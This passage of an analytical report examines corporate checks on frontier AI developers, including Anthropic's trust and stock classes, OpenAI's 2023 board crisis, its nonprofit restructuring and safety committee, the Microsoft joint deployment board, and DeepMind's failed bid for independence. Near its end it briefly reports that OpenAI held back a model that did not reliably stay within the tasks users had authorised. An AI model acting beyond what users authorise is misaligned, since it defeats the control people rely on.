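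The certificate of incorporation, which anyone can request from the State of Delaware, partly answered the criticism. In the version in force in 2024, changing its provisions on the trust took the approval of at least 75 percent of the board as well as a stockholder vote. This rule gave the trust more protection with each director it elected:

| Size of board | Directors elected by the trust | Votes needed for 75% | Trust-elected directors who must agree, if all the others do |
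|---|---|---|---|
| Five | 1 | 4 | 0 |
| Five | 2 | 4 | 1 |
| Five | 3 | 4 | 2 |
| Seven, if the same rule applied | 4 | 6 | 3 |

At first, the trust had elected only one of the five directors, so the other four could have proposed weakening the trust over that director's objection. Once the trust had elected three, stockholders could change the certificate only if at least two of those three agreed. The trust could also replace a director who seemed likely to agree, if it learned of the plan in time.

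A separate trust agreement governs the trustees, and a rule that requires directors' consent to amend the certificate may not protect that agreement. According to Morley and colleagues, the agreement lets the company, and groups of stockholders who have held enough stock for long enough, go to court to enforce the trust. Somebody needs this power because a purpose trust has no beneficiaries who could sue. The power should matter only when trustees break the trust's terms. Even so, it lets people whose profits the trustees might reduce sue them for doing too much, while members of the public have no right to sue if they think the trustees are doing too little.

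Anthropic has at times reassured investors in ways that would worry anyone relying on the trust. Time's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI's Mistakes* (2024) reports that after OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, investors and clients asked Anthropic's general counsel, Brian Israel, whether the same thing could happen at Anthropic. He told them all that it could not. His answer was defensible then, because the trust was only beginning to gain its seats. Three years later it is harder to defend, because a board chooses the company's chief executive, and four directors elected by the trust could now dismiss Amodei by four votes to three.

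### Five classes of shares

Anthropic reorganised its voting rights when it sold shares to the public in November 2026. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document that US companies file before such a sale, sets out five classes of stock:

| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, founders and others | One per share, adding up to 49.9% of the general vote | Yes |
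| N | Mainly business partners | None, except where the law requires a vote | Yes |
| T | The trust | Elects and removes a majority of directors | No |
| F | A company that belongs to the seven founders | 50.1% of the general vote | No |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Certain limited matters only | No |

The general vote elects the three directors whom the trust does not choose and decides most other questions put to stockholders. The founders can win any such vote because their single Class F share always carries 50.1 percent of it. Libnanews' *Anthropic* explains that the share's weight adjusts when Anthropic issues new stock. Each founder has one vote on how to use the share. If they cannot reach a majority, its votes generally follow those of the Class A holders. Seven founders who all vote cannot tie on a yes-or-no question, but six could split evenly, which would leave the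 decision to public shareholders.

Class N stock keeps the largest outside investors out of most votes. Zinner reports that after the sale Amazon owned 14.6 percent of Anthropic's stock and Google 13.4 percent, before counting some extra shares that the underwriting banks could buy. Both hold Class N, so neither can vote against a director who delays a model. The chip and cloud companies that bought shares alongside the public offering also hold Class N. The voting limit answers part of the worry in the 2024 forum post, which was written when outsiders could not tell how much voting power the big investors had. But Class N stock generally becomes Class A when its owner sells it to an unrelated buyer, which ends the protection for those shares.

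The trust's power over the board also makes Anthropic a "controlled company" under Nasdaq rules, which means it does not need a fully independent committee to nominate directors. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters story, reports that Anthropic is using this exemption to put its president, Daniela Amodei, on that committee. According to Zinner, the same committee receives advance notice when the trustees plan to appoint a new trustee. This notice does not give the committee a veto, but the trust's designers also required trustees to consult the directors and the chief executive about such appointments. The people the trust supervises therefore get several chances to comment on the choice of new trustees.

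The board also has a safety and risk committee. KSL names two members: Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former official in the Trump White House. Neither is known for AI research, but Narasimhan comes from an industry that cannot sell a product until regulators approve it, which may help him when he has to consider an expensive delay. The committee answers to the full board, as all board committees do, so it adds expertise to the directors' decisions but not a second party that could refuse.

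### Whether founders and employees can overrule the trust

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz read the filing in detail and concluded that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. If he is right, the trust's independence depends on people inside the company it supervises.

The filing's cover page is consistent with his reading. Class E stock exists only to give employees a vote on "certain limited matters", and overriding the trust would be an obvious candidate. But the cover page doesn't list those matters or the size of the majority they require, so his conclusion remains a knowledgeable reader's unconfirmed interpretation.

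The founders would probably need help to reach a supermajority. Their Class F share gives them 50.1 percent of the general vote, enough to win an ordinary vote but not one that requires a supermajority. Financial Express also lists about 243 million Class A shares for each of the seven founders, or 1.7 billion in all, including some options and unvested awards. At about 3.2 percent each, they would together hold up to 22 percent of Class A, which would add another 11 points in the general vote and bring them to roughly 61 percent.

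The following table uses hypothetical thresholds. It assumes that the Class F share counts in full and that every eligible share votes.

| Share of the general vote needed to override the trust | Support the founders would need from other Class A holders |
|---|---|
| Two-thirds | About 14% of their votes |
| 75% | About 35% |
| 85% | About 61% |

If the threshold were two-thirds, the founders could override the trust with the support of a small minority of other stockholders. Many employees also own Class A shares, so their votes might be enough. At 85 percent, the founders would need most of the public shareholders, who might agree if the trust were costing them money. The rule could instead, for example, require the founders and the holders of Class E to approve a change in separate votes, which would leave public investors, Amazon and Google with no say.

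Having to assemble a coalition of founders and employees would be a real obstacle if employees voted independently. Several thousand employees are harder to persuade than seven founders who are friends, and recent reporting suggests that some of Anthropic's staff want more caution than its leaders do. But according to Mowshowitz, Anthropic allots Class E votes almost entirely in proportion to the shares that employees have pledged to charity. An early employee who has pledged a hundred times as many shares as a new colleague would have about a hundred times as many votes. This favours people who have pledged much of their wealth, which is some evidence that they care about the mission. It also favours long-serving staff, who are more likely to be close to the founders, and all employees work for a company that the founders run.

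The trust's value then depends on which danger worries you. The structure looks strong against outside investors who want faster releases, because most of the biggest ones have no vote and the rest cannot outvote the founders. It is weaker if the founders change their minds. If they came to believe that a rival's progress justified breaking a safety pledge, and persuaded enough of their staff, they might be able to override the trust's objection and drop the pledge. In February 2026, Anthropic's leaders used that kind of reasoning about rivals when they dropped the promise to pause, so this isn't far-fetched.

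Overruling the trust would still take longer and attract more attention than rewriting a policy. A listed company can hardly hold a stockholder vote in secret. The trustees could explain their objections during the vote, and employees, journalists and lawmakers could respond. A check is worth more if its target needs many people's help to remove it, and has to do so in public, than if a private meeting is enough, because a breach becomes riskier, though still possible.

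### After the founders leave

The founders' control can end. According to Libnanews, if fewer than three eligible founders remain for 90 days in a row, a further 450-day period begins, after which Anthropic takes back the Class F share without paying for it. At least five of the seven founders would have to leave first, and the process would then take about a year and a half.

Class A holders would then elect the three general directors on their own, and the trust would keep its seats. According to Mowshowitz, the employees' Class E stock expires along with Class F. If insiders can overrule the trust only because of those two classes, the trust might be most secure after the founders have gone. Mowshowitz expects the trust to run Anthropic from then on.

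KSL adds that the board would then divide into three groups of similar size, each serving a three-year term. Companies once used such staggered boards to discourage hostile takeovers, because a buyer who wins one election gets only about a third of the seats. Anthropic has also planned for the trust losing its Class T stock. Even if the stock passed to someone who did not share the company's mission, directors would still have to follow the provisions on its public benefit purpose. The filing describes such arrangements as a way to "preserve long-term flexibility if circumstances change".

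These plans may come too late to matter. Anthropic expects AI systems to take over much of the work of building their successors within a few years, and the founders are likely to remain in charge throughout that period. The credibility of pledges about the next few generations of models therefore depends on the arrangements that apply while the founders control Class F.

### How the trustees have used their position

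The trust has had trouble keeping all five seats filled. Two of the five original trustees left within a year: Jason Matheny, the head of RAND, in December 2023, and Paul Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center, in April 2024. The trust did not replace either immediately. In January 2026 it appointed Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of California's Supreme Court who was then president of the Carnegie Endowment (Anthropic, 2026). One of the five seats was empty again when the company filed its final prospectus.

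Vacancies shift power among the remaining trustees, who appoint new ones by majority vote. With four in office, three must agree on a fifth, so any two can keep the seat empty. Trustees serve one-year terms, and their peers can renew them any number of times. Annual renewal lets the group drop a member who does no work, but it would also let three trustees who get on well with management drop one who does not.

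Some critics doubt, based on the trust's choices, that it will ever force a confrontation. Mowshowitz thinks it looks like a good governance body and not an AI safety body. The departures of Matheny and Christiano partly support his view, since Christiano was a leading researcher on how to keep AI systems under human control. Cuéllar's background is in law and international affairs, and the directors on the safety and risk committee come from the drug industry and government.

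A trustee who cannot assess a technical risk has to rely on someone else's account of it, and the people who know most about Anthropic's models work for Anthropic. Anthropic could reply that it always wanted a mixture of expertise, including national security, public policy and social enterprise. Choosing a good director also depends more on judging character than on understanding neural networks. Both points are fair, but they don't remove the trustee's reliance on others to assess technical risks.

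This makes the trust's say over the outside reviewers of Anthropic's risk reports more important than it sounds, because those reviewers might warn the trustees that a model is dangerous. Having a say over the reviewers still doesn't let the trustees stop the model.

The trust's clearest recent chance to defend a pledge came in February 2026, when Anthropic changed its scaling policy. The board had to consult the trust but did not need its consent. The trustees could have argued against dropping the promise to pause, and could have tried to replace the directors who voted for the change. They may not have objected, since they could reasonably have accepted the company's argument that pausing alone would do little good. Whatever they advised, Anthropic made its most important safety pledge conditional in the same month that the trust gained the right to elect four of the company's seven directors.

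## Whether a check survives its use: OpenAI's board and its successors

Anthropic's trustees have never publicly used their power against the company's leaders, but the directors of OpenAI's nonprofit did in November 2023, when they dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. Five days later he had his job back, and three of the four directors who had removed him were leaving the board.

### Five days in November 2023

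The directors' legal position was strong. OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit, and when it later set up a business to raise money, the nonprofit kept control. The nonprofit's board chose the chief executive, and no investor, including Microsoft, the largest, had a seat on it. The directors' duty was to OpenAI's mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. OpenAI told investors to view their money "in the spirit of a donation".

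On Friday 17 November, four of the six directors removed the other two, Altman and Greg Brockman, from the board. They also fired Altman, and Brockman, who was the board's chair and OpenAI's president, resigned from the company that day. The four were Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist; Adam D'Angelo, who runs the website Quora; Helen Toner, a policy researcher; and Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur. They explained publicly that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board" (quoted in Quartz's *OpenAI's new safety committee has some suggestions*), but gave no examples.

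Over the weekend the directors discussed Altman's return, decided against it and hired an outsider as interim chief executive. By late Tuesday they had agreed to take him back. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board, while D'Angelo stayed and two new directors joined him. Altman accepted an outside investigation and stayed off the board until March 2024, so the directors did win some concessions through their legal power.

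### What the directors did not control

More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the directors resigned and reinstated Altman. The employees also had money at stake. The investment firm Thrive Capital was about to lead a purchase of their shares at a price that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, and Altman's dismissal put the sale in doubt.

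Microsoft made the staff's threat to leave believable. Its chief executive, Satya Nadella, announced that Altman and Brockman would run a new research group there, and the staff claimed in their letter that Microsoft had promised jobs for everyone. Microsoft also supplied the data centres where OpenAI trained its models and had rights to use OpenAI's technology. Semafor reported that OpenAI had received only a fraction of Microsoft's latest $10 billion investment, much of it as computing credit. Nadella didn't threaten to withhold any of this. He publicly supported OpenAI throughout, but he told an interviewer that Microsoft was "below them, above them, around them".

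Reuters reported that some investors were considering a lawsuit. They would probably have struggled to win, because the directors' duty was to the mission and OpenAI had warned investors about that. But investors could also refuse to put in more money, and the company was spending heavily and would soon need new funding.

The board therefore had the legal right to decide who ran OpenAI, but other people controlled what the company needed to exist. Owners of an AI developer normally have the power that Hart and Moore described, because a researcher who leaves loses access to the developer's models and chips. Microsoft's offer largely removed that penalty, and with it much of the board's power over the staff.

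To illustrate how this changed the directors' choice with invented figures, suppose they valued OpenAI under a new leader at 10, OpenAI under Altman with a different board at 4, and OpenAI without staff at 0. They dismissed Altman to get the 10. Once they believed that the staff would leave, holding out would get them 0, while giving in would get them 4.

Directors who valued an empty OpenAI more highly could have refused. According to the staff letter, the directors had told executives that destroying the company "would be consistent with the mission", and Sutskever later testified that Toner had said something to that effect. Closing OpenAI might have served the mission if it had ended work that the directors thought dangerous, but the same people would have continued that work at Microsoft, where no nonprofit board could dismiss anyone.

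### Conflicting accounts of the dismissal

The new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate. OpenAI published only a summary of the findings, in March 2024. WilmerHale concluded that the old board had acted within its broad discretion, but that Altman's conduct did not require his removal. It attributed the dismissal to a breakdown of trust, not to concerns about product safety, the pace of development or OpenAI's finances. It found that the directors had acted on a shortened timetable, without warning important partners or giving Altman a chance to respond, and had not expected the dismissal to destabilise the company.

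Toner gave a different account in a podcast interview that May. She said that Altman had withheld information from the board for years and had several times described the company's safety processes inaccurately. She also said that the directors had learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter and that Altman had not told them he owned OpenAI's startup fund. According to Toner, the directors acted with the secrecy that WilmerHale criticised because they thought Altman would do everything he could to undermine them if he learned of their plan in advance.

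Bret Taylor and Larry Summers, the two directors who joined after the crisis, rejected her criticism in *The Economist*. They relied on WilmerHale's findings and said they had found Altman "highly forthcoming".

Sutskever testified under oath in October 2025 in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. He had written a 52-page memo for the independent directors that accused Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying". Most of its material came from Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer. He agreed with Toner about Altman's honesty but with WilmerHale about the process, which he said was rushed because the board was inexperienced. He had not expected the staff to feel strongly either way.

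WilmerHale and Toner disagree less about safety than they appear to. WilmerHale may be right that no particular product worried the directors, and Toner may be right that they could not supervise safety while relying on a chief executive they did not believe. On either account, the directors were not enforcing a specific safety pledge. The directors' action in November 2023 tested whether a board could remove a developer's leader, which is much more drastic than delaying a model.

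### Weak power or poor preparation

Some people think the board lost because it handled the dismissal badly. It didn't tell the staff what Altman had done, and it gave Microsoft almost no notice. Murati, its first choice as interim chief executive, soon joined the effort to bring Altman back. A board that had published its evidence and lined up a successor the staff respected might have kept Altman out.

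The staff may also have been bluffing. Business Insider later reported that many of them did not want to work for Microsoft. If the directors had waited a few weeks, some employees might have decided to stay, but going that long without its leading researchers could have done OpenAI lasting damage.

Staff did not revolt against Altman when Toner's allegations became public in 2024 or when Sutskever's did in 2025, which counts somewhat against this reading. This evidence is weak, because by then the share sale had gone through and several of the people most worried about safety had left. Employees' private messages from that weekend would be better evidence. Better communication might have saved the board if employees mostly asked for reasons, but probably not if they mostly asked about their shares.

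The most informative evidence would be a second case, in which a well-prepared board explained itself fully, had a successor ready, and had secured computing power that no partner could withdraw. If that board also lost, poor preparation would be a bad explanation for the first defeat. No such case has occurred at a frontier developer.

The two readings also overlap. A board needs far more than legal authority if it must win over the staff and find another source of chips before it can dismiss someone. Toner and McCauley concluded in *The Economist* in 2024 that self-governance "cannot reliably withstand the pressure of profit incentives", and those incentives have grown since. SmartAsset's *OpenAI Stock IPO* puts OpenAI's valuation in early November 2026 at $1.25 trillion, more than fourteen times its valuation in the 2023 share sale.

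### How the attorneys general kept the nonprofit in charge

The failed dismissal put the nonprofit's control at risk. Audacy's *OpenAI may move forward with new business structure, partnership with Microsoft* traces OpenAI's restructuring effort back to Altman's removal and return. OpenAI first proposed to end the nonprofit's oversight of the business, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). It dropped that plan after intervention by the attorneys general of Delaware and California, Kathy Jennings and Rob Bonta. Both had legal authority over OpenAI because it is a Delaware nonprofit with charitable assets in California.

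In October 2025, OpenAI completed a recapitalisation, which changed who owns its shares and what rights those shares carry. The business became a public benefit corporation, and the nonprofit was renamed the OpenAI Foundation. Bloomberg's *Musk Lawyer Vows Legal Fight to Unwind OpenAI Restructuring* (2025) reports that the foundation received a 26 percent stake and Microsoft received 27 percent.

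The foundation has the right to appoint the company's directors through a separate kind of share, Class N, so its control doesn't depend on the size of its stake. Bracy (2026), in *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status*, points out that the foundation could sell its whole stake and still control the board. The arrangement protects the foundation's power when new investors buy in, but if it sold its stake, it would have no financial reason to care how the company performed.

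OpenAI's promises to the California Attorney General (2025) are in a signed memorandum of understanding. Together with its commitments to Delaware, they create several of the powers that a second party can hold:

| Power | Who holds it | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Appoint and remove the company's directors | The foundation's board | That board can decide to give up its Class N stock |
| Require safety measures or halt a release | The foundation's Safety and Security Committee | The foundation can change the committee's authority after notifying the attorney general |
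| Refuse changes to the company's mission, a sale of the company, or new Class N stock | The foundation's board | Most of its directors may also sit on the company's board |
| Attend company board meetings and see what its directors see | The committee's chair | He is an observer there, without a vote |
| Receive 21 days' notice before the foundation consents to major changes | California's attorney general | The memorandum does not give him a veto over them |

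The memorandum describes the foundation's power to appoint directors as "sole" but does not use that word for the power to remove them, so it leaves open whether other shareholders could also remove a director. Bracy, who runs a group that campaigned over the restructuring, calls the foundation's control over the board's membership "almost complete".

On safety and security, the company's directors must consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. This is stricter than the balancing normally required of a public benefit corporation's directors. Bracy complains that OpenAI's articles of incorporation leave "safety and security decisions" undefined. But Not For Private Gain, a campaign that opposed OpenAI's original plan, notes that the attorneys general count everything the committee does as a safety and security issue. If the committee takes up the internal use of a new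 model, for example, the directors must judge it by the mission alone. This gives the committee some of the residual control that a narrowly worded pledge leaves with the developer. It is less clear whether the rule covers a danger that the committee ignores.

The committee's power to halt releases applies even when a model is below the risk thresholds in OpenAI's framework, so OpenAI cannot defeat it by raising the thresholds. The memorandum also required the company and the foundation to sign a contract giving the committee "an effective approval right" over the company's safety decisions. The attorney general must receive that contract and any important amendments to it.

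The overlap between the two boards is the main weakness. Delaware required only two of the foundation's directors, including the committee's chair, to stay off the company's board, and gave OpenAI a year to arrange it. The rest may serve on both, so directors supervise themselves much of the time. Directors with two seats must take annual training on their duty to the mission, but the company's chief compliance officer helps provide it. The Danish evidence in favour of separate boards suggests that OpenAI should have separated its own more fully.

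California's 21-day period gives the attorney general time to go to court or negotiate. He can hire experts at the foundation's expense, and the period does not begin until OpenAI has supplied all the required information. San Francisco's Superior Court hears any dispute under the memorandum, and neither side can end the memorandum without the other's written consent. That makes it far harder to rewrite than a safety policy, although a future attorney general could agree to drop it.

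### Musk's lawsuit and who can enforce the mission

Under Delaware law, the attorney general represents the people a nonprofit is meant to benefit, which in OpenAI's case is all of humanity. Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and gave it $38 million, tried to enforce its mission himself by suing in 2024. He argued that Altman, Brockman and OpenAI, with Microsoft's help, had in effect stolen a charity. According to The Free Press Journal's *'The Judge & Jury Never Actually Ruled On The Merits'*, he wanted $150 billion in damages, Altman's removal and the reversal of the 2025 restructuring.

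Musk lost on 18 May 2026. A nine-person jury in Oakland, California, took less than two hours to find that he had sued too late, and Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted its advisory verdict and dismissed his claims. The law allowed three years to sue for breach of a charitable trust and two for unjust enrichment. IBTimes Australia's *Musk-Altman Feud Latest* (2026) gives the cut-off dates as August 2021, November 2021 and August 2022, depending on the claim, and the jury found that any harm to Musk had occurred before those dates. The court never decided whether OpenAI had broken its charitable duties. Musk promised to appeal. His company xAI has since filed an appeal against OpenAI in a separate case about trade secrets.

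Musk testified that he had not understood how far OpenAI had changed until 2023, while OpenAI argued that he should have known much sooner. Time limits on lawsuits make it harder to enforce a pledge that a developer abandons gradually, because each step may look too small to sue over until the deadline for the early ones has passed. Musk's case also shows that private enforcers can have mixed motives. Owning a competing AI company gave him a strong reason to pursue OpenAI when others would not, but the remedies he sought would also have crippled a rival.

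The attorneys general have no competing product, and both promised to keep holding OpenAI to its commitments. Bracy reports that California's attorney general has confirmed an ongoing investigation into OpenAI, without saying what it covers. Her coalition of more than 50 organisations has also asked the US Securities and Exchange Commission to make OpenAI tell investors about the risks of nonprofit control before it sells shares to the public. Altman has said the sale will not happen before 2027. Clear warnings would make it harder for shareholders to claim later that a safety decision had cheated them, but shareholders might still not accept the decision. In 2023, some of OpenAI's investors considered suing despite having had a plain warning.

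### Whether the safety committee has stopped anything

When OpenAI (2024) announced the Safety and Security Committee in May 2024, Altman was a member and the committee could only make recommendations to the full board. He left that September, when it became an independent oversight committee under Zico Kolter, who heads the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University. Quartz reports that the committee could now delay a release until OpenAI had resolved safety concerns, and that it had reviewed test results for the o1-preview model before the launch.

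In an interview soon after the recapitalisation, Kolter said the agreements with the two states largely confirmed powers that his four-person committee already had, including the power to request delays. The Independent's *Who is Zico Kolter?* reports that he declined to say whether the committee had ever halted or changed a release, because its proceedings are confidential.

Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen calls the nonprofit's control "illusory" because he sees no evidence that the nonprofit has ever imposed its values on the business (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2025). The 2023 dismissal was an attempt to do so, but it lasted only five days. However, one would expect a confidential committee to leave little public evidence, whether it was strict or inactive. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer and frequent critic of OpenAI, was more hopeful. He thought the commitments could matter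 a great deal if board members took them seriously, but could also "just be the words on paper", The Independent reports.

OpenAI's decisions in 2026 gave the committee several chances to show which it was. Altman announced the August training pause himself, in a post that ETV Bharat reproduces. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), the company released GPT-6 Astra in September despite the model's Critical rating for cybersecurity, after strengthening protections against harmful cyber actions. The committee's approval right should naturally have applied to that release.

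The decision later that month to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra was also of a kind the committee has the power to make. The model did not reliably stay within the tasks users had authorised. That fault may not cross any threshold for dangerous capabilities, but the committee can halt a release for reasons the thresholds do not cover. But the explanation came from Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, who said in CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* that the model "didn't quite meet the bar". Associated Press' *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (2026) attributes the delay to concerns OpenAI's researchers had raised.

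The committee may have pressed for any of these decisions in private. Managers may also have stopped because they expected the committee to refuse, in which case the veto worked without being used. Or the committee may have had little to do with the decisions. OpenAI's description of the process is consistent with all three possibilities. Under the company's *Preparedness Framework*, the committee oversees managers' decisions about safeguards but does not make them. In November 2026, OpenAI wrote that its safety determinations "may be reviewed" with its internal Safety Advisory Group and "overseen" by the committee, but it did not promise there that the committee approves each one.

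The committee could make itself more credible, without revealing trade secrets, by publishing some months after each major release whether it had approved the model, required changes or refused. At present the attorneys general can find this out more easily than the public, because OpenAI's senior managers must be available to meet California's office every quarter. Employees can also write to the committee. Three researchers did, and OpenAI later dismissed them, though it denies that their warnings were the reason, according to Reporter.gr's *H OpenAI αρνείται ότι απέλυσε ερευνητές που προειδοποιούσαν για τους κινδύνους*.

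In every publicly known pause of 2026, OpenAI's managers said they wanted to wait. The committee's veto would face a real test only if managers wanted to release a model and the committee refused. The committee would have some advantages over the board of 2023. Delaying one model threatens employees' wealth and Microsoft's plans less than dismissing a popular chief executive does, and the attorneys general would have a written promise to enforce. But the company would still depend on its staff, investors and suppliers of computing power, none of which the committee controls.

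## Whether partners, suppliers and rivals restrain a developer

Other companies rent chips to a developer, sell its models, invest in it and compete with it, so they control many things that its own overseers do not. Microsoft's offer of jobs to OpenAI's staff in November 2023 showed that a business partner can help defeat a developer's board. It is less clear that a partner would use that power to hold a developer to a safety pledge.

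### The Deployment Safety Board

OpenAI and Microsoft came closest to sharing decisions about releases. According to a statement that OpenAI (2023) prepared for that year's AI safety summit in Britain, they set up a joint Deployment Safety Board. On paper, either company needed the board's approval to deploy a model above a certain level of capability.

Microsoft's *2023 UK AI Safety Summit Response* (2023) describes a review that the companies required when a model crossed an agreed capability threshold. The review had to take place before the model's first release or first use in a product. Staff prepared documents for the board on the model's risks and what they had done about them, including simulated attacks and, where appropriate, tests by outsiders. Microsoft then ran its own safety review of each product that used the model.

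The board dealt only with deployment. OpenAI wrote that the board did not cover earlier decisions, such as whether to train a model of a certain size. The board therefore gave Microsoft no say over OpenAI's training runs, even though OpenAI was developing its frontier models in Microsoft's data centres.

Neither company appears to have published the board's membership or voting rules. If each company had half the seats and approval took a majority, either could block a release, but a company with a casting vote could approve its own releases. It would also help to know whether the members were safety researchers or executives with sales targets.

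### The test in India

Microsoft reportedly bypassed the board at least once. According to Roose (2024) in the New York Times, Daniel Kokotajlo, a former governance researcher at OpenAI, said he had been told that Microsoft quietly began testing a new version of its Bing search engine in India in 2022 without the board's approval. Some OpenAI employees believed this version contained GPT-4, which OpenAI had not yet released. Kokotajlo said the board learned of the test from reports of Bing acting strangely towards users, and then did nothing to stop a wider rollout.

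Frank Shaw, a Microsoft spokesman, at first denied that the test had used GPT-4 or any other OpenAI model. He said Microsoft first released technology based on GPT-4 in early 2023, after a predecessor of the board had approved it. After the article was published, he reversed his denial and said Bing had run a small test that mixed in results from an early version of the model that became GPT-4. He said the board had not reviewed the test beforehand, although approval came later.

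Two later accounts support Kokotajlo. According to NeuronFeed, Rosie Campbell, a former OpenAI safety researcher, testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit that Microsoft had deployed the model in India before the board evaluated it. Madhyamam Online's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims* summarises an investigation that The New Yorker published in April 2026. In that version, OpenAI advised against the test and Microsoft went ahead. If so, OpenAI's refusal did not stop Microsoft, even though the decision was a joint one.

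Microsoft could ignore the board because it had the model and its own data centres to run it on. In its 2023 statement, OpenAI named Microsoft as the only outside company to which it distributed the weights of its most powerful models. The decision was therefore joint only if Microsoft chose to ask the board.

There may be an innocent explanation. Microsoft dates the board's processes to 2021, but Shaw spoke of a predecessor that was still reviewing releases in early 2023, so it is unclear which rules applied in 2022. Microsoft staff may also have thought a small test did not count as a deployment. But users in India were already talking to the model, and later approval could not protect them from anything it did before then.

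### Disputed statements about the board's approvals

OpenAI's nonprofit directors were supposed to supervise the company, but they relied on Sam Altman to tell them what the joint board had decided. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of a book excerpt by the Wall Street Journal reporter Keach Hagey, describes a meeting in the winter of 2022 at which Altman told the directors that the joint board had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4. Helen Toner, one of the directors, later learned that it had approved only one. Altman also failed to tell them about the test in India.

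In a similar account from The New Yorker, summarised in IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Insiders Claim Sam Altman is Lying, Manipulative, and Untrustworthy*, Toner asked for the paperwork and found that the most controversial features had not been approved. TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope* lists the India deployment among the red flags that led the directors to dismiss Altman. Windows Central reports that OpenAI's lead counsel disputed the allegations about India.

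Another allegation comes from Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, who testified that Altman falsely told her OpenAI's lawyers had decided a new model could skip the joint board (Peters, 2026, *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn’t trust Sam Altman’s words*). Musk's lawyer made what looks like the same claim about GPT-4 Turbo while questioning an expert witness, but he presented it as something he still had to prove (Piedmont Exedra). The trial ended without a finding on whether the claim was true.

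If Toner's account is right, the joint board did some good even though it could not stop Microsoft. It evidently withheld approval from two of the three enhancements, and it kept records that a director could compare with what the chief executive had told her.

It is unclear whether the board still operates. Microsoft's *2025 Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2025) describes the company's own review of every flagship model it added to its Azure OpenAI Service in 2024. Microsoft could presumably refuse to offer a model that failed this review. But OpenAI could sell the model directly, so it would lose some customers but could still release the model.

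### DeepMind's bid for independence

DeepMind, a London AI company, tried to restrain Google when Google acquired it in January 2014. DeepMind's founders made an ethics board a condition of the sale. Hal Hodson reported in the magazine *1843* in 2019 that the two sides had signed an agreement giving this board control over any artificial general intelligence (AGI) that DeepMind built. AGI has no settled definition, but usually means a system that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people.

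Google never published a list of the ethics board's members. In her book *Supremacy* (2024), the journalist Parmy Olson describes a single meeting, held in 2015 at the headquarters of SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company. Musk, who had been invited to help oversee DeepMind, attended the meeting and co-founded OpenAI, a competitor to DeepMind, before the end of the year.

DeepMind's founders then spent years negotiating for legal independence. According to Olson's report in the Wall Street Journal in May 2021, they wanted a legal structure like those nonprofit groups use, because they thought no single company should control such powerful technology. Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, told staff that spring that Google had ended the talks. A board of mostly senior Google executives would instead review the ethics of DeepMind's work. In 2023 Google merged DeepMind with its other main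 AI laboratory to form Google DeepMind, led by Hassabis.

DeepMind's founders had the most bargaining power before they sold the company to Google. Afterwards, Google owned DeepMind's models, paid its researchers and supplied its computers. DeepMind lost £477 million in 2019, and its parent company wrote off £1.1 billion of DeepMind's debts that year. If the founders had walked out, they would have had to leave the models behind and find someone else willing to cover losses of that size.

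Google also had a reasonable case for keeping control of DeepMind. Otherwise it would have gone on paying for a laboratory it could no longer direct, and an independent DeepMind might have had to seek other investors, as OpenAI did. Hassabis arguably has more influence over Google's AI today than he would have had from outside. But that influence depends on what he and Google want at the time. In 2014, DeepMind's founders reportedly secured a promise that the military would not use their technology. In February 2025, Google dropped a public pledge not to build AI for weapons or surveillance, and Hassabis co-wrote the post explaining the change.

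### The artificial general intelligence clause

OpenAI remained a separate company and tried to limit Microsoft, its partner, by contract. When Microsoft invested in 2019, it gained rights to OpenAI's technology, but those rights excluded AGI, which OpenAI's charter defines as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". OpenAI's nonprofit board would decide when the company had built such a system, and Microsoft would then keep rights only to earlier models.

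The AGI clause in OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft was meant to keep the most powerful technology out of an investor's hands, but it would not have stopped OpenAI from building or releasing anything. It also gave both companies a financial interest in how OpenAI's board applied a vague definition, since OpenAI could free itself from its largest partner by declaring AGI early. In December 2024, The Information reported that the companies had agreed on a financial test the year before. Under that test, OpenAI would reach AGI when its systems could generate the maximum profits it owed its earliest investors, about $100 billion, though a model could become dangerous long before it earned that much.

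In 2019, Microsoft also gained power over one of OpenAI's safety pledges. OpenAI's charter promises that if a careful rival comes close to building AGI first, OpenAI will stop competing and help. Dario Amodei, who then worked at OpenAI, made this "merge and assist" promise his main safety demand in the negotiations with Microsoft. As the deal closed, he discovered that Microsoft had received a veto over any such merger, according to Tech Brew's summary of The New Yorker's account of his notes. Because the pledge required OpenAI to act, Microsoft could use its veto to stop OpenAI from keeping it.

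In October 2025, as part of OpenAI's recapitalisation, OpenAI and Microsoft agreed that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI. This addressed the complaint that OpenAI would be judging its own case. But the agreement also made the verdict matter much less, because it gave Microsoft rights to OpenAI's models and products until 2032, including models built after AGI, subject to safety guardrails. The panel's verdict would still end OpenAI's duty to share revenue with Microsoft.

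The companies removed that remaining consequence in April 2026. Under the new terms they announced, OpenAI's payments, which are subject to a total cap, continue until 2030 whatever its technology achieves. Microsoft's licence still runs to 2032 but is no longer exclusive. These changes seem to leave the panel little of importance to decide.

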